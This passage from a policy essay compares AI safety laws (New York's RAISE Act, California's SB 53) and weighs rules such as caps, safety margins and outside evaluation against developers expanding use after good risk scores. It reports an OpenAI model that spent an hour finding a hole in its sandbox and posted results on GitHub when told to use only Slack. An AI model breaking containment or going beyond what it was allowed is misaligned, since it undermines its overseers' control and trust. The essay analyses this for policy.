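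As in California, developers set their own thresholds under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), but they must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules.

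A large developer can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers who owns the company and how to contact it, so a developer with very worrying test results could still meet these conditions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of the act that required an independent audit every year. The final version's sections on transparency and reporting don't require one.

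| | Who sets acceptable risk | Is a number required? | Who checks | What follows from a bad figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear guide | The commission | Usually | Commission staff | The commission normally refuses the change |
| EU code | The developer | Measurable tiers, but no common limit | AI Office | More safeguards and a new assessment; the EU can intervene under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | The developer | No | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | Whatever the developer's framework says |
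| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | No | New state office; the attorney general can sue | Whatever the developer's framework says |

### Do good scores make regulators lenient?

At Davis-Besse, a reassuring estimate helped persuade the regulator not to insist on the December shutdown, but this case doesn't show that risk figures make regulators more lenient on average. Without an estimate, the commission's staff might have insisted on the shutdown, or they might have relied on the operator's assurances and let the plant run even longer. Bank supervisors have also let banks hold less capital when they report lower risk, but there too this was the purpose of the rules.

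None of the AI decisions described so far involved an authority relaxing a rule or declining to act because of a safety score. The closest case is California's response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. That decision depended on the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers losing control of a model only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, so even a serious break-in may not be reportable.

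The lack of an AI example is weak evidence that scores have no such effect. The state laws are new, and New York's isn't yet in force. California also exempts companies' reports on internal use from its public records law, so if an official asked no further questions because of a good rating, outsiders would probably never know.

American state regulators also have few opportunities to be lenient. Moses points out that no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Where officials can't block a release, they have no approval decision in which to be too lenient. If scores influence these officials, they are more likely to affect which companies the officials investigate and how many questions they ask.

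A regulator could test whether a developer's overall risk rating makes its staff more lenient. It could give two groups of staff the same risk reports, with the rating removed from one group's copies, and count the problems each group wants to investigate. If staff who saw a rating of "very low" consistently wanted to investigate fewer problems, the rating would be making them more lenient. The experiments on numbers and judgment suggest that this is possible, but none of them tested regulators.

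Companies' voluntary frameworks could also reassure lawmakers enough that they decide regulation is unnecessary. This did not happen in California, where the legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks, but found their reporting inconsistent and made reporting mandatory.

### Why regulators need the figures

Regulators would often have less basis for acting without reported figures. For example, before SB 53 took effect, xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own published limit on dishonesty. If a large developer did the same now, the attorney general could cite the published limit and result to argue that the company had broken its own framework. A promise to keep models "reasonably honest" would be much harder to enforce.

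The same law gives companies a reason to avoid firm numbers. A developer that publishes a strict limit can face a fine for breaking it, while one that promises to "consider" test results takes little legal risk. A court might decide that limits worded as loosely as xAI's do not bind the company at all. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the weak standard at least came from a regulator, whereas under this law the company chooses the standard the state will judge it by.

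Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving the state some power to check. Looking back on the law's first year, the report argues that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. (One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the reports.)

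The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that "mere transparency is insufficient". These positions are partly compatible, because reports can show a regulator that a company's risk is too high, but in California they don't give the regulator the power to stop the company.

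California may go further. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside AI companies and wider incident reporting. According to Moses, these were due on November 16. Independent verification would bring California closer to the nuclear system. There, the commission's staff review an operator's analysis before approving a change and maintain their own risk models of operating US plants. Still, an auditor could confirm that a company had met its own limit without checking whether the limit was safe.

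## Rules that limit extra risk-taking after a good score

Suppose an AI agent performs a million actions a month and fails at one in 1,000, which is 1,000 failures a month. In tests, its successor fails at one in 2,000, and the developer plans to let customers use it ten times as much. The new agent would then fail 5,000 times a month, or 10,000 times if the test result is wrong and it is no more reliable than the old one.

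Five kinds of rule could prevent some of these failures. A developer can combine them, and some do nothing unless another rule limits use.

### Report total failures as well as the rate

The easiest remedy is to publish expected use next to every failure rate, which changes what people conclude from the score. The developer above would have to announce that the rate has halved and that it expects 5,000 failures a month instead of 1,000. It should also mention any new access the AI has, such as to a payments system.

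Both facts should be given as numbers, so that neither gets extra weight because of its format. Chang and colleagues found that people give more weight to numbers than to words. Their experiments are a reason to expect this to help, but apparently nobody has tested it on release decisions.

The figures would take little work to compile, since a developer already has to forecast use to know how many chips it needs. But companies may not want to publish them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power as commercially sensitive, and computing power gives a rough idea of how much people use a model. Reporting only the expected growth in use would reveal less.

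This remedy fails if the forecast is too low, or if people see the total and don't mind it. The developer can still expand as much as it likes.

### Limit use whatever the score

A cap limits exposure directly. For example, a developer could promise that a new model's use won't exceed three times its predecessor's in the first six months. Such a cap works even if the tests are worthless, and the developer gains nothing by making the score look better. There is also some theoretical support for caps, since in Trammell's model all further safety work reduces risk once a developer can't add any more capability.

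According to Johnson, Anthropic will experiment with a similar rule, a two-week delay before it uses frontier models to train future ones. If staff give a new model 1,000 long tasks a day during the delay, and it does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks, they have about a 10% chance of seeing this on the first day and a 75% chance within two weeks. If it happens once in 100,000 tasks, the chance within two weeks is 13%. So the delay should be a clear improvement on the 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, but it will still miss rare failures. It is also only a trial, and it covers only one use of a model.

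Limited use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model was told to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI's tests had not caught this kind of behavior. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and later restored limited access. If it had trusted the original tests and given everyone the model, the same failures would have happened on a much larger scale.

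The main objection to caps is that they waste real safety gains. If each action by the agent above is worth $1, a cap of 3 million actions a month gives up $7 million of value to prevent 3,500 failures. The cap is worthwhile only if the average failure costs more than $2,000. It would be wasteful for an agent that sometimes books the wrong meeting room, but could easily be justified for one that might damage a hospital's records.

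A cap also gives developers less reason to make their models safer. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to a legal limit on computing power for AI research but prefers a law that ties new models to better safeguards, because such a law rewards companies for building safer technology.

Caps can fail when developers expand something the cap doesn't count. An agent limited to 3 million actions could still be given access to more valuable systems. Other industries offer only partial precedents. The US nuclear regulator's ceiling on a plant's total risk depends on a risk estimate, so a bad estimate can make it ineffective. The floor that limits how much banks can gain from using their own models is a closer precedent, but the EU only began phasing it in last year.

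### Widen the margin after a bad prediction

A developer that allows a margin for error relies less on its measurement. If the agent's developer saw five failures in 10,000 tests, its best estimate of the failure rate is 1 in 2,000. But the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 950, which is no better than the old agent. Real use may also differ from the tests.

To allow for that, the developer could use its own record:

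planning failure rate = measured failure rate × margin

The margin could be the largest ratio of actual to predicted failures among recent models. If the worst of them failed 25% more often in use than in tests, the margin would be 1.25, and the developer would plan for a failure rate of 1 in 1,600. If a later model failed twice as often as predicted, the margin would rise to 2. Developers with more accurate predictions could therefore expand faster.

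The first version of Anthropic's policy included a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced it with informal estimates of how much further models might improve, saying the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine exactly how large the buffer should be. This is a fair criticism of any particular number, but a poor reason to have no fixed buffer.

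Anthropic's risk reports must now review some of its past decisions, but its policy does not call for a larger safety margin after an error. There has been at least one such error. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". The original report had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models.

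A margin would not have fixed the omission in that case, because Anthropic had left out a source of risk altogether, and multiplying the measured risk by 1.25 or 2 would not have included it. A growing margin also depends on frequent failures, so it is more useful for faulty refunds than for catastrophes. It can also put honest developers at a disadvantage, because those that look harder for failures in use will find more of them and end up with a larger margin.

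Nobody seems to have tried a growing margin on AI releases. The closest precedent is the higher capital multiplier for banks that failed backtests, which was too small and came too late to deter much underreporting of risk.

### Have outsiders check the tests

Outside testing can make an inflated score less likely, because evaluators who don't profit from a release have less reason to choose easy tests or interpret ambiguous results generously. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's own safety documents: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

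Outsiders can also catch bad arguments. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models that automate research, and found the evidence inadequate for the claim that catastrophic risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence that appeared after the model's release supported that conclusion.

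Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that the public can't judge its conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so how it interprets an unclear threshold can determine whether an external review is required.

The review can also come late, about a month after the decision. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally approve the report before the board and the trust receive it. Reviewers get it within a week of when the board and the trust do, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

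Since October 2026, some evaluators have had much better access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work inside Anthropic with access comparable to that of its own staff, and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio.

Anthropic can still require redactions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely and say whether redactions mattered, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR instead of checking the argument.

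ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), apparently describing the same assessment, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. This doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for automated research, because that threshold compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the work.

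Evaluators may also depend on the company they evaluate. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. METR needs Anthropic's permission to be in the building. An evaluator that expects to lose access or money after a harsh report may soften it without being asked. Anthropic's criteria for external reviewers exclude people with a financial interest in the company, but reviewers will still depend on the company for access unless a law guarantees it.

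This remedy is expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It adds that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Outside checking has a long but mixed record in other industries. US nuclear regulators do it routinely, but German supervisors approved bank models that were too optimistic, and Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. Having outside checkers work inside an AI company is too new a practice to have a record.

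### Decide the consequences before the test

Under the fifth remedy, a developer decides what each result will lead to before it knows the result. The developer above could publish a rule that a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 allows 2 million actions a month, and that 10 million actions require a rate of 1 in 10,000. If it then measures a rate of 1 in 2,000, it can't decide that this is good enough for ten times the use without publicly changing the rule.

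The easier the rule is to change, the less it limits risk-taking. Anthropic's board must approve any new version of its policy, and the company must publish it with a list of changes by the day it takes effect. Changes are therefore public but not very hard to make. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. The first was a rewrite, and two of the next four revised the threshold for automated research. These revisions may well have been improvements, since Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to define. A 60-day wait before any looser rule took effect would still allow improvements but make it harder to change a rule for the sake of one release.

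Tests fixed in advance go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests beforehand, partly because its most accurate tests changed so often that getting board approval first was impractical. A developer can partly avoid this problem by fixing only the consequences of a result in advance and choosing the test later, or preferably having somebody else choose it.

OpenAI has set points at which it must stop and review a model, but it has not set a score the model must reach. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes three stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, because the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. Public release brings far more users, some of whom will try to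 misuse the model. OpenAI reviews the safety of the model and its safeguards before moving the model to the next stage.

Reviewing a model before staff use it is sensible, because staff use is when the model first gets access to the company's own systems. But OpenAI runs the review itself, and under its current framework its leaders can reject the safety group's advice. OpenAI also wants safety cases for training, but it calls these an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

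Strict consequences can discourage honest measurement, as Karnofsky said of Anthropic's old promise to pause. Suppose use can double at a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 but can't grow at 1 in 1,990. A tiny change in the result then changes permitted use by a million actions a month, and staff will be tempted to find a reason to rerun the test. If permitted use instead rises in proportion to reliability, the same change in the result adds or removes only 10,000 actions a month. But the developer can then gain a little from every small improvement in its figures, much as a bank can when it calculates its own capital requirement. Proportional limits therefore work best when someone other than the developer runs the test.

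A developer that keeps a strict rule may also lose customers to one that doesn't. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal for limits on several companies. Each would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model, before passing an agreed threshold. OpenAI did not specify the threshold.

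In other industries, rules set in advance have worked better when the organization bound by them couldn't rewrite them. NASA relaxed its own certification rule for the Shuttle's engines several times, whereas a US nuclear operator can't change the limits set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No one has tested whether an AI company would keep a rule that was hard to change.

### The same release under each rule

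The table applies each rule to the agent from the start of this section. The cap is 3 million actions a month, the margin is 1.25, and the outside evaluators are assumed to find the true failure rate. Neither the margin nor the outside test limits use by itself, so for those two rules the developer has also promised to keep expected failures at the old level of 1,000 a month.

| Rule | Monthly actions allowed | Failures if the rate really halved | Failures if the rate didn't change |
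|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Report exposure | 10 million | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Cap | 3 million | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Margin for error | 1.6 million | 800 | 1,600 |
| Outside test | 2 million if the rate halved, 1 million if not | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Consequences fixed in advance | 2 million | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The order of the rules depends on the invented figures. For example, a cap of 1 million would have been the strictest rule. More generally, the last column shows that, of these rules, only an accurate outside test allows less use when a score is false. The cap and the fixed consequences limit the damage from a false score without detecting it, and the margin covers the error only if it is large enough, which here means a margin of 2.

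Even a rule that holds failures at 1,000 a month lets the developer offset the entire safety gain by increasing use. If use had stayed at a million actions a month, the better agent would have failed only 500 times, so 1,000 failures is an offset of 100%. To leave the public with half of the gain, the developer would have to lower its limit to 750 failures, which allows 1.5 million actions.
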